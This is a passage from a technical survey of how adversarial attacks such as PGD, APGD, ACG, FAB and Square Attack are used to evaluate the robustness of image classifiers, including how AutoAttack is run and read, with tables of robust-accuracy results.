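| Adversarial training (Mądry et al.), CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry et al.), MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

The first row shows a 2020 defence by Jungeum Kim and Xiao Wang, and its drop of 12.48 points is the largest in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases. It used nine runs rather than five, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

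Gowal and colleagues removed this advantage by giving both attacks the same number of gradient computations. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, 180 runs of tuned PGD left 44.51% accuracy, and 20 MultiTargeted runs for each of the nine wrong classes left 44.05%. For a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On all four CIFAR-10 networks in their study, one targeted run per class reduced accuracy more than hundreds of untargeted restarts did.

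The choice of loss also affected how two ImageNet networks compared. Under ordinary PGD, a network with additional "denoising" layers appeared more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust.

On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker than the untargeted one on six of Croce and Hein's nine networks, by up to 1.4 points, and stronger on only two. Gowal and colleagues attribute this reversal to the shape of the logits. They compared the logits' gradients at random points around test images and found that their CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear within the perturbation budget, but the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues was not. Without this near-linearity, the loss for a single target class can have many peaks, and dividing the runs among nine classes leaves too few restarts for each.

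Results on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly support this explanation. With equal computation, its accuracy was 73.56% under the targeted attack and 74.13% under the untargeted one. On the less linear network by Mądry and his co-authors, accuracy was 88.89% under the targeted attack and 88.49% under the untargeted one. Using nine times as many restarts lowered accuracy under the targeted attack to 88.45%.

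### Changing the loss or the step size

Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to CW lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over the 43 networks, and switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it by 5.5. APGD's average gain over PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was only 0.84 points.

The whole gain from the DLR loss comes from nine networks: the Atzmon network, two by Pang and colleagues, and the six on which plain PGD with steps of 2ε had clearly beaten APGD. On the other 34, the DLR loss left accuracy about 0.2 points higher on average than cross-entropy did. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 46.03% with DLR and 44.56% with cross-entropy. An evaluator who cannot tell in advance whether a defence distorts the loss has good reason to run the attack with both losses.

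The CW and DLR losses are about equally strong on most networks, but CW is sometimes much weaker. When each loss was used with the best of the seven attacks, CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR on some networks, and never more than 5 points lower. Under ℓ2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

Yu and Xu varied the loss and the step rule separately on the TRADES network. With cross-entropy, adding momentum and a shrinking step size to PGD lowered accuracy from 55.46% to 55.21%. Changing only the loss lowered it to 54.23% with CW, 54.39% with DLR and 53.42% with a loss of their own.

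### Rescaling the logits during the attack

The loss that Yu and Xu propose keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by the gap between the two highest before applying softmax:

$$L(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}, \qquad T \approx 1 .$$

The program recalculates Δ for each image at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The two highest logits are then always about 1 apart, so the gradient cannot vanish.

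On the Atzmon network, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.06% with the rescaled version. The lowest accuracy on RobustBench for this network was 39.77%, from a set of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations. On a much more robust CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy left 67.96% accuracy and the rescaled loss left 65.96%, compared with 65.87% on RobustBench. The rescaled loss gave a less accurate estimate of robustness on MNIST, where it left one network with 94.88% accuracy, compared with a best known figure of 91.40%.

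Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error weakens cross-entropy even where the gradient doesn't vanish, because rounding errors grow relative to the gradient as the image approaches the decision boundary. Their own test casts doubt on this. On the TRADES network, where the gap between the top logits is below about 10, ordinary PGD performed nearly the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the attack should have improved if they were the cause.

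Rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, which may explain the gain better than rounding error does. Take logits of 5, 4.99, 4 and 3, with the first class correct. Ordinary cross-entropy puts about two-thirds of the wrong-class weight on class 2, the easiest to reach, and the rest on classes 3 and 4. After rescaling, the correct class leads the others by 1, 100 and 200, and class 2 gets practically all the weight, as it would with the CW loss. Yu and Xu observed that attacks on ordinary cross-entropy often came close to the boundary within a few steps and then failed to cross it. A gradient that keeps pulling towards several classes at once could produce this pattern without any rounding error.

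*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed T = 1 with a value calculated at every step. This value maximises the useful part of the gradient relative to the rounding error. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is about 1.1, so the change is slight. The new version lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with T = 1, and on two ImageNet networks it was slightly weaker.

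### Combining losses in one attack

A margin loss can also give the attack a poor direction when the gradient of one logit is so much larger than that of the other that it alone determines the direction. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found this problem in six of 17 defences published since 2018. Their attack, which splits the loss and explores the two terms separately, lowered the accuracy of these six by about 2 percentage points more than the best existing single attack.

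*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses during a single run. The CW loss was the most reliable single choice on average, but on some networks it did worse than cross-entropy. Combining cross-entropy with CW lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR by 1.39 points.

The same idea works in APGD. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), wanted an untargeted attack as strong as APGD-T that didn't need a separate run for each class. Their Variant A computes the first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from the untargeted DLR loss. On a deterministic network, this changes only the direction of the first step. But that step has size 2ε and takes most pixel values to the edge of their allowed ranges,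 so it largely determines where the search begins.

Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR phase. Each step picks the class currently ranked tenth, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one, and maximises the negated targeted DLR loss for that class, pushing the image away from it. When the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images, the attack switches to the ordinary DLR loss. Variant B starts with DLR and continues with cross-entropy.

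The table shows robust accuracy for four adversarially trained networks of the same architecture at ε = 8/255. All attacks used 100 steps and no additional restarts. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | APGD-CE | APGD, untargeted DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
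| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On CIFAR-10, Variant A+ came within 0.15 points of APGD-T in a seventh of the time (275 seconds against 1,938). The order of the losses matters, because Variant B was weaker than the plain DLR attack on all four networks, with 69.55% on CIFAR-10.

It is less clear why a single cross-entropy gradient helps so much. Switching losses could have a side effect. While the image is correctly classified, cross-entropy is positive and the DLR loss is negative. If the program keeps the initial cross-entropy as the best loss so far, no correctly classified point can replace the starting point, and APGD returns there every time it halves the step size. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say whether they reset the best loss.

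They suggest replacing APGD on the untargeted DLR loss with the new variants in AutoAttack. The benefit would be small wherever APGD-T also runs, since adding Variant A+ to APGD-T lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.12 points on the 12 networks they tested.

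## Other norms, search directions and starting points

Besides choosing the loss and the step-size rule, an attacker can measure the budget in another norm, move along a direction other than the gradient, start from a different point, or leave the allowed region for part of the run. Such changes lowered measured robust accuracy by several percentage points under ℓ1 budgets, but most lowered it by less than one point against adversarially trained networks under ℓ∞ budgets.

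### ℓ1 budgets and the pixel range

The common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 12, which allows 12 pixel values to go from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 to change by about 1/255 each. Under the norm limit alone, the steepest step would put the whole budget into a single pixel value, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein derived the steepest step that satisfies both limits. It moves the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For random images at ε = 12, this changes about 25 values, because each can move by 0.5 on average.

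The pixel range also complicates the projection. To shorten a perturbation δ to ℓ1 length ε, the ordinary projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change and sets changes smaller than λ to zero. Earlier ℓ1 attacks did this and then clipped the image to [0, 1]. The exact projection onto the overlap of the ball and the pixel range takes both limits into account when it chooses λ:

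$$|\delta_i| \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \min(|\delta_i|-\lambda,\ r_i)\big), \qquad \text{with } \lambda \text{ such that } \sum_i |\delta_i| = \varepsilon .$$

Here r_i is the distance from the original value to the end of its range in the direction of the change. (If clipping alone brings the total to ε or less, λ is zero.)

For example, suppose an image has pixel values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the budget is 0.6 and the proposed perturbation is (1.0, 0.4, 0.2). The ordinary projection subtracts 0.4 from each change, stopping at zero, and gives (0.6, 0, 0). Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the attack uses a sixth of its budget. The exact projection subtracts 0.05 and caps the first change at 0.1, which gives (0.1, 0.35, 0.15) and uses the full budget. Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage version never ends up further from the original image than the exact one. In their simulations,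 the two-stage version landed far inside the ball when a step changed fewer than 50 values. The exact version takes about as long to compute as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

Their ℓ1-APGD combines this projection with steps whose sparsity changes during the run. Each step moves the k pixel values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. At first, k is a fifth of all values (614 on CIFAR-10), which lets the attack explore quickly. After every 4% of the run, the attack sets k to two-thirds of the number of values in the best point so far that differ from the original image. If k has fallen by 5% or less, the attack also divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, the step size returns to its initial value, ε, and the search resumes from the best point.

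The stronger version runs 30% of its iterations within a radius of 3ε, 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε, and projects the image onto the smaller region each time the radius shrinks. Points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges of the allowed region, and a search confined to that region takes many iterations to reach them. But these points are in the interior of a larger ball.

The table shows robust accuracy for four of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks in the main test, with ε = 12 and 1,000 images. SLIDE is a 2019 version of PGD that always changes 1% of the pixel values per step. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD each ran for 100 iterations, with ℓ1-APGD using the cross-entropy loss. The gradient-free Square Attack used 5,000 queries.

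| Network | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1-APGD | 66.6% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks (Rice et al.) | 32.3% | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Engstrom et al.) | 14.2% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 33.3% | 41.4% | 20.2% |

ℓ1-APGD was stronger than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 networks, by 5.6 points on average. The exception was k-winners-take-all, a defence that disrupts gradients, and there the gradient-free attack beat both. The exact projection explains only part of the advantage, since adding it to SLIDE helped only slightly.

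Other attacks match ℓ1-APGD when given around 1,000 iterations. A 2019 attack by Wieland Brendel and colleagues left 35.2% accuracy on the ℓ2-trained network after 100 iterations, but 24.2% after ten restarts, the same as ℓ1-APGD on two losses. ℓ1-APGD's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer iterations, which matters most in adversarial training. Earlier attempts to train with ℓ1 versions of PGD had produced networks that resisted few attacks other than the one used in training. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD per batch produced a network with 60.3% accuracy at ε = 12 under an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next best network. Yan and colleagues still used the sparse step in 2026 to train networks against several norms at once.

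### Conjugate directions

Gradient steps are inefficient when the loss rises steeply along some directions and gently along others, because the search keeps crossing the steep direction and makes little progress along the gentle one. The conjugate gradient method, which dates from 1952, corrects each new direction using the previous one. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, built an attack on it called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). With vᵏ as the gradient at step k, the search direction is

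$$s^{k} = v^{k} + \beta^{k} s^{k-1}, \qquad \beta^{k} = \frac{\langle -v^{k},\, y\rangle}{\langle s^{k-1},\, y\rangle}, \qquad y = v^{k-1}-v^{k},$$

and the image moves by α·sign(sᵏ) before projection. ACG keeps APGD's step-size schedule but drops its momentum term.

Suppose the gradient for two pixel values is (3, 1) at the first step, which is also the first direction, and (−1, −1) at the second. Then y = (4, 2) and β = 6/14 ≈ 0.43, so the new direction is about (0.29, −0.57). ACG therefore raises the first value and lowers the second, whereas PGD would lower both.

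ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of 64 RobustBench networks, using the CW loss and five runs of 100 iterations. The median gain was a little under half a percentage point. The two attacks took about 21 and 22 minutes on the network where the authors timed them. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three-quarters of the networks.

The largest gain, from 49.7% to 55.8%, came on a CIFAR-10 network by Gavin Ding and colleagues. Yamamura and his co-authors used this network to test when the new directions matter. Using them only while the step size was 2ε preserved the whole gain. Introducing them only after the step size was first halved gave 50.9%, so the benefit comes from the wide early search.

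ACG also switches between wrong classes more often than APGD. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once during the attack for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under APGD. When ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two attacks had ended on different classes 96% of the time. APGD-T also tries different classes, by targeting them one after another, so ACG would probably add less to an evaluation that already includes APGD-T than its gain over untargeted APGD suggests.

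*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) found that β sometimes reached about 500, which makes the new direction almost the same as the old one. The paper's revised attack, ReACG, recalculates large values of β from gradients scaled to unit length. It also keeps the initial step size for 43% of the run instead of 22%. With the CW loss, ReACG left accuracy 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than APGD did on ten ImageNet networks. APGD remained the strongest of the three attacks on three CIFAR networks, each of which combined two models.

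### Adaptive scaling and transfer

Tao and colleagues replaced the sign step, which amounts to a poor choice of step size for each pixel value, with adaptive scaling in an attack called AdaMI. It keeps a momentum vector m and, for each pixel value, a running average qᵢ of the squared momentum:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \frac{v}{\|v\|_1}, \qquad q_i \leftarrow \rho\, q_i + (1-\rho)\, m_i^2, \qquad x'_i \leftarrow x'_i + \alpha_t\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{q_i}} .$$

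Projection follows as usual. With ρ = 0, the ratio mᵢ/√qᵢ is the sign of mᵢ, so the method becomes PGD with momentum. With a larger ρ, a value whose momentum has dropped to a tenth of its usual size moves about a tenth as far. The overall step size α_t is proportional to 1/√t.

The paper proves that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave, which means that every local maximum is a global one. Tao and his co-authors consider this a reasonable assumption within a small perturbation budget. However, Mądry and his co-authors found many separate maxima around single images, which suggests otherwise.

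The main experiments measure transfer, the rate at which images built to fool one network also fool others. They provide little information about AdaMI's strength against the attacked model, because every attack almost always succeeded against it. The table shows success rates at ε = 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks initially classified correctly. All attacks targeted an ordinary ResNet-34.

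| Attack | ResNet-34 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| APGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| AutoAttack | 99.6% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| Momentum with sign step | 100% | 36.8% | 47.2% | 26.0% |
| AdaMI | 100% | 38.4% | 51.5% | 28.0% |

Most of the improvement in transfer came from momentum. Adaptive scaling added 1.6 to 4.3 points and increased computing time by about 14%. APGD and AutoAttack transferred no better than PGD, even though they are stronger tests of the model they attack. A high transfer rate is therefore not a reason to prefer an attack for measuring white-box robustness.

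There is some evidence that AdaMI improves white-box attacks on models that answer questions about images. On one such model, LLaVA-1.5, PGD lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 22.1%, momentum with the sign step lowered it to 20.9%, and AdaMI to 18.5%. The paper has no white-box comparison on adversarially trained classifiers, where a better optimiser would have more room to improve on PGD.

### Starting points

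Random restarts are less varied than they appear, because different starting points around an image can produce similar logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew random starting points around images and compared the logits from a robust CIFAR-10 network. The average distance between two sets of logits was only 0.38.

The alternative chooses a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. PGD then starts from the resulting point, and each restart uses new weights. This raised the average distance to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps reached only 0.43, so the spread in starting points comes from the random weights.

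Tashiro and his co-authors shortened the PGD run that followed by two steps to offset the two extra steps, so the total stayed the same. With 20 restarts, the new starts lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network. A tuned version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.00% with 3,000 gradients per image, while the MultiTargeted attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

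On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the method helps more on strongly nonlinear networks. This doesn't fit the MNIST result, because Gowal and his co-authors found the MNIST network less linear within its perturbation budget than the CIFAR-10 networks. The method did produce the 2020 entry in the public MNIST contest, using a million gradients per image.

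*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Ye Liu et al., 2022) adapts the starting points to the network under attack.

### Leaving the allowed region

Searching outside the budget, as ℓ1-APGD does early in its run, can also help in ℓ∞. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly leaves the allowed region. It targets a few likely wrong classes in turn, for up to 150 steps each, and halves the step size α every 30 steps. In each 30-step period, the limit on the perturbation is ε + α for the first ten steps and ε for the rest, except for one step at ε − α that pulls the image inwards.

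At ε = 8/255, the first step size is 4/255, so the limit starts at 12/255, then drops to 8/255, and then to 4/255 for one step. In the next period, the limits are 10/255, 8/255 and 6/255. After every step, the program clips a copy of the image to the true budget and checks the copy's label. Every success therefore satisfies the threat model, even if the search is outside the budget.

On 95 of 105 RobustBench networks, this attack left lower accuracy than AutoAttack, with on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The differences in accuracy were small. On the top CIFAR-10 network, by Bartoldson et al., accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%. But the differences were not just due to luck. When AutoAttack was run with 100 random seeds on 18 images that only this attack had broken for one network, it failed every time on ten of them.

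Much of the speedup must come from using few target classes and from later restarts that skip images far from misclassification, since relaxing the constraint doesn't explain it. Without the relaxation, the same attack left 73.71% accuracy on the top network, exactly AutoAttack's result, and on six networks the relaxation lowered accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.27 points. AutoAttack is also a computationally heavy baseline, since Square Attack accounts for most of its forward passes. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD on the DLR loss alone left 67.78% accuracy with 642 backward passes per image, and Pan and colleagues reached 67.55% with 62. When they added the relaxation to the APGD runs inside AutoAttack, accuracy on two networks fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points.

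None of these ℓ∞ methods has replaced plain APGD in standard evaluations. AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Researchers short of computing time tend to run a reduced version of the standard attack instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from APGD with 40 steps instead of 100, together with Square Attack, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's, a difference as large as ACG's typical gain over APGD.

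## Running APGD within AutoAttack

With AutoAttack, the evaluator doesn't have to make most of the choices described so far, because Croce and Hein fixed the losses, step-size rules, iteration counts and restarts in advance. AutoAttack runs APGD-CE and APGD-T, then two other kinds of attack, FAB-T and Square Attack. The evaluator still has to supply a model that the attacks can use properly, and a mistake in doing so can make the result meaningless.

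### Preparing the model

The model should be in inference mode so that an image gets the same logits every time. In training mode, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and batch normalisation rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch. In inference mode, dropout is off and batch normalisation uses stored averages.

AutoAttack gives the model images with values between 0 and 1 and expects logits in return, according to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Most networks, however, are trained on normalised images, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation (about 0.25 for CIFAR-10). The normalisation therefore has to be the model's first layer. If the evaluator normalises the images beforehand, a budget of 8/255 allows changes of only about 2/255 in the original pixel values. Clipping to [0, 1] also ruins the images,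 because normalised values run from about −2 to 2.

Any softmax layer at the end of the model must be removed. If the attacks receive probabilities instead of logits, confident predictions cause the vanishing gradients described earlier. Gradients must also flow from the logits back to the image, so the code around the model can't turn off gradient computation or convert the data to ordinary arrays along the way.

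The record of an evaluation should also include the numerical precision and the library versions. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed a model's accuracy on 5,000 unaltered ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points, probably because of small differences in resizing. Comparing the accuracy on unaltered images with the published figure before starting the attack takes little compute and can catch many set-up errors.

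The budget also needs to be set carefully. In a lightly modified copy of the AutoAttack script on Hugging Face, ε defaults to 0.3, the usual MNIST budget. An evaluator who forgot to change it for CIFAR-10 would measure robust accuracy near zero for almost any network.

Since September 2021, the code has also logged a warning if the model's outputs change between identical runs or look like probabilities, if the model runs an optimisation at test time, or if it has too few classes for the targeted attacks.

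### From 1,000 images to one figure

The script first classifies the unaltered images and sets aside those that the model gets wrong. It attacks the rest with APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order. Once an attack finds a misclassified version of an image, the script removes that image, so later attacks run only on the images that remain.

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical images through the sequence. The last column gives the approximate number of forward and backward passes for an image that survives the stage.

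| Stage | Images entering | Newly lost | Images left | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 1 |
| APGD-CE, 100 iterations | 920 | 290 | 630 | 200 |
| APGD-T, 9 targets of 100 iterations | 630 | 35 | 595 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T, 9 targets of 100 iterations | 595 | 1 | 594 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 594 | 2 | 592 | 5,000 |

The robust accuracy is 592 out of 1,000, or 59.2%. Dividing by the 920 images that the model initially classified correctly gives 64.3%, which is not the robust accuracy. The attack success rate is 40.8% if the 80 initial errors count as successes, and 328 out of 920, or 35.7%, if they are excluded.

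Square Attack's two successes are a poor measure of its strength, because it ran only on images that three other attacks had failed to break. It might have broken 200 if run on its own. The script therefore has a second mode that runs every attack separately on all correctly classified images. This mode takes longer, but it is the right one for comparing attacks.

Running the faster attacks first saves time because Square Attack doesn't have to run on the images they break. Robust models therefore take the longest to test, since an image that no attack breaks needs about 9,700 passes, roughly half of them for Square Attack. On a single V100 graphics processor, Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours for a wide CIFAR-10 network with 62.8% robust accuracy. A small ImageNet network with 25.3% robust accuracy took 1.6 hours, on half as many images. They repeated each evaluation with four random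 seeds, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points, so one run is normally enough.

### FAB-T

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the logits as linear around the current image and calculate where a wrong class t would draw level with the correct class y. In ℓ∞, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the distance to that boundary is

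$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}.$$

If the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute values in the denominator add up to 80, the estimated boundary is 0.025 away, or about 6.4/255. The attack moves to a point on this boundary, with a bias towards the original image, and overshoots slightly because the estimate is inexact. Once the label has changed, the attack moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and starts again from there, so the perturbations it finds tend to get smaller. AutoAttack counts a success if the smallest perturbation is within ε.

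FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. It can therefore find adversarial examples when another attack fails because of its step size or the scale of the logits. But it still depends on the logits' gradients and fails where these are useless. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. FAB-T targets one wrong class at a time, and AutoAttack runs it for the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.

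### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search that uses only the model's scores, so it can expose models that defeat the other three attacks by making gradients useless. The ℓ∞ version in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by ε. Each later step picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below its original value. The attack keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and discards it otherwise. The search ends at the first misclassification or when the queries run out.

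The squares get smaller during the run, much as APGD's steps do, but on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack begins with squares that cover 80% of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the published schedule shrinks them from 29 pixels wide to 4 by the end of the 5,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters, are especially sensitive to them. Throughout the run, nearly every pixel value stays at one end of its allowed interval, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie.

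### The standard, plus and rand versions

The sequence above is the standard version for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. For ℓ1, the script runs APGD-CE with five restarts and reduces the number of APGD-T targets to five.

The plus version adds untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and runs both of these and APGD-CE with five restarts each. It is considerably slower, and the gain is usually small. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, targeted FAB (FAB-T) was at least as strong as untargeted FAB with five restarts in nearly every case. FAB-T was the weaker of the two on MNIST, but Square Attack was stronger than both there.

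For classifiers with a random component, the rand version runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, and averages 20 gradients at every step. It leaves out FAB because FAB stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where the label may change from run to run. Even with averaging, the test isn't reliable for every randomised model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble.

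A result labelled only "AutoAttack" is therefore ambiguous. Its date can also matter, because until August 2020 the released package ran untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB.

### The 2020 evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defences and compared the results with the robust accuracy that each model's developers had reported. AutoAttack's figure was lower for 48 of the models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop was on the kernel-based MNIST defence, from 64.25% to zero. Some of the small differences may have other causes, since a few developers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models.

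In the one exception, AutoAttack left the model with 52.84% accuracy. The model's developers had reported 52.81% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and his co-authors from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The best single attack, APGD-T, left 44.28%, while APGD-CE and FAB-T each left 44.75%. The four attacks together fooled the network on 24 more of the 10,000 images than APGD-T alone, because attacks of similar strength don't all succeed on the same images.

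None of the four attacks would have been reliable alone. The table shows how many of the 49 reported figures each attack lowered by itself, and its largest gap to the best attack on any one model.

| Attack | Reported figures lowered | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD-T | 45 | 12 points |
| FAB-T | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 89 points |

FAB-T did worst on k-winners-take-all, the defence that disrupts gradients, where it did not succeed on any image. Square Attack reduced that model's accuracy to 20.44%. On the Jacobian-regularisation defence, FAB-T did better than Square Attack, leaving 58.13% accuracy compared with 71.43%, but APGD-T left only 0.53%.

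These results are for defences from 2018 to 2020. For many of the models that Croce and Hein later added to their public list, the developers reported an accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's figure, presumably because they had run AutoAttack themselves. There were exceptions, such as a 2020 model with a reported accuracy of 71.22% and a true accuracy of at most 1.35%.

### What each attack adds

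Against current robust models, most of AutoAttack's computing time adds very little to the attack's success. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched its parts on and off in tests of four kinds of model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three were ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the fourth used k-winners-take-all. The table shows the results for one of the adversarially trained networks, a WideResNet, and for the k-winners-take-all model, at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞.

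| Attacks run | WideResNet: success rate | Passes per image | Time | k-winners-take-all: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 74 s | 64.3% |
| and APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 75.6% |
| and FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 75.6% |
| and Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 86.5% |

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks, FAB-T and Square Attack, took more than three-quarters of the time and broke no further images. Results were almost the same on the other two ordinary networks, where FAB-T broke one additional image in total and Square Attack broke none. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack broke 109 images that the three gradient-based attacks had missed.

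Melis and colleagues define the success rate as successes divided by all images, without mentioning images that the model misclassifies before any attack. Their pass counts show that these images count as successes. Square Attack broke no images on the WideResNet, so it must have used all 5,000 queries on every image it received. It raised the average by 3,393 passes per image, so it received about 67.9% of the images. This matches the 67.8% not already listed as successes, so the 32.2% that were listed must include the images misclassified from the start. The same calculation agrees to within three passes for all three ordinary networks in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It fits the k-winners-take-all model poorly, but the definition is the same. The WideResNet's robust accuracy is therefore 67.8%.

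With all four attacks running, random starting points and gradient averaging changed the success rate by at most 0.2 points on the ordinary networks and 0.5 points on the other network. None of the models was random, so these results don't show whether averaging helps against randomised defences. Averaging left the number of passes almost unchanged, so it cannot have used the 20 gradients per step that the rand version uses.

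### When to drop the last two attacks

Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models and saving the full sequence for cases where the evaluator suspects that the gradients are misleading. But a developer may not suspect it. On 31 of the 40 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adding the other three AutoAttack attacks to APGD-T lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the remaining nine, it lowered accuracy by between 0.65 and 13.8 points.

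The gap between the two APGD attacks separates these groups fairly well. On eight of the nine networks where the other attacks mattered, APGD-T left accuracy at least 7 points lower than APGD-CE did. The gap was above 5 points on only three of the other 31. The k-winners-take-all model in the 2025 test also fits this pattern, since APGD-T raised the success rate by 11 points on that model and by no more than 4 on any ordinary network. A large gap is a good reason to run the whole sequence, but a small one doesn't prove that the remaining attacks would find no more adversarial examples.

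Evaluations on MNIST need Square Attack. On eight of the nine MNIST networks, the other attacks in AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 to 5.6 points after APGD-T, and nearly all of this drop came from Square Attack.

During development, the two APGD attacks are enough to compare versions of an adversarially trained network on colour images. A rough estimate may need even fewer iterations. Croce and colleagues ran APGD-T with three targets and 20 iterations each, a fifteenth of its usual total, on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness and came within 0.5 points of the full evaluation on average. A final result for a new defence should come from the full sequence, because other researchers will compare it with full results and because new defences are the most likely to have unsuspected gradient problems.

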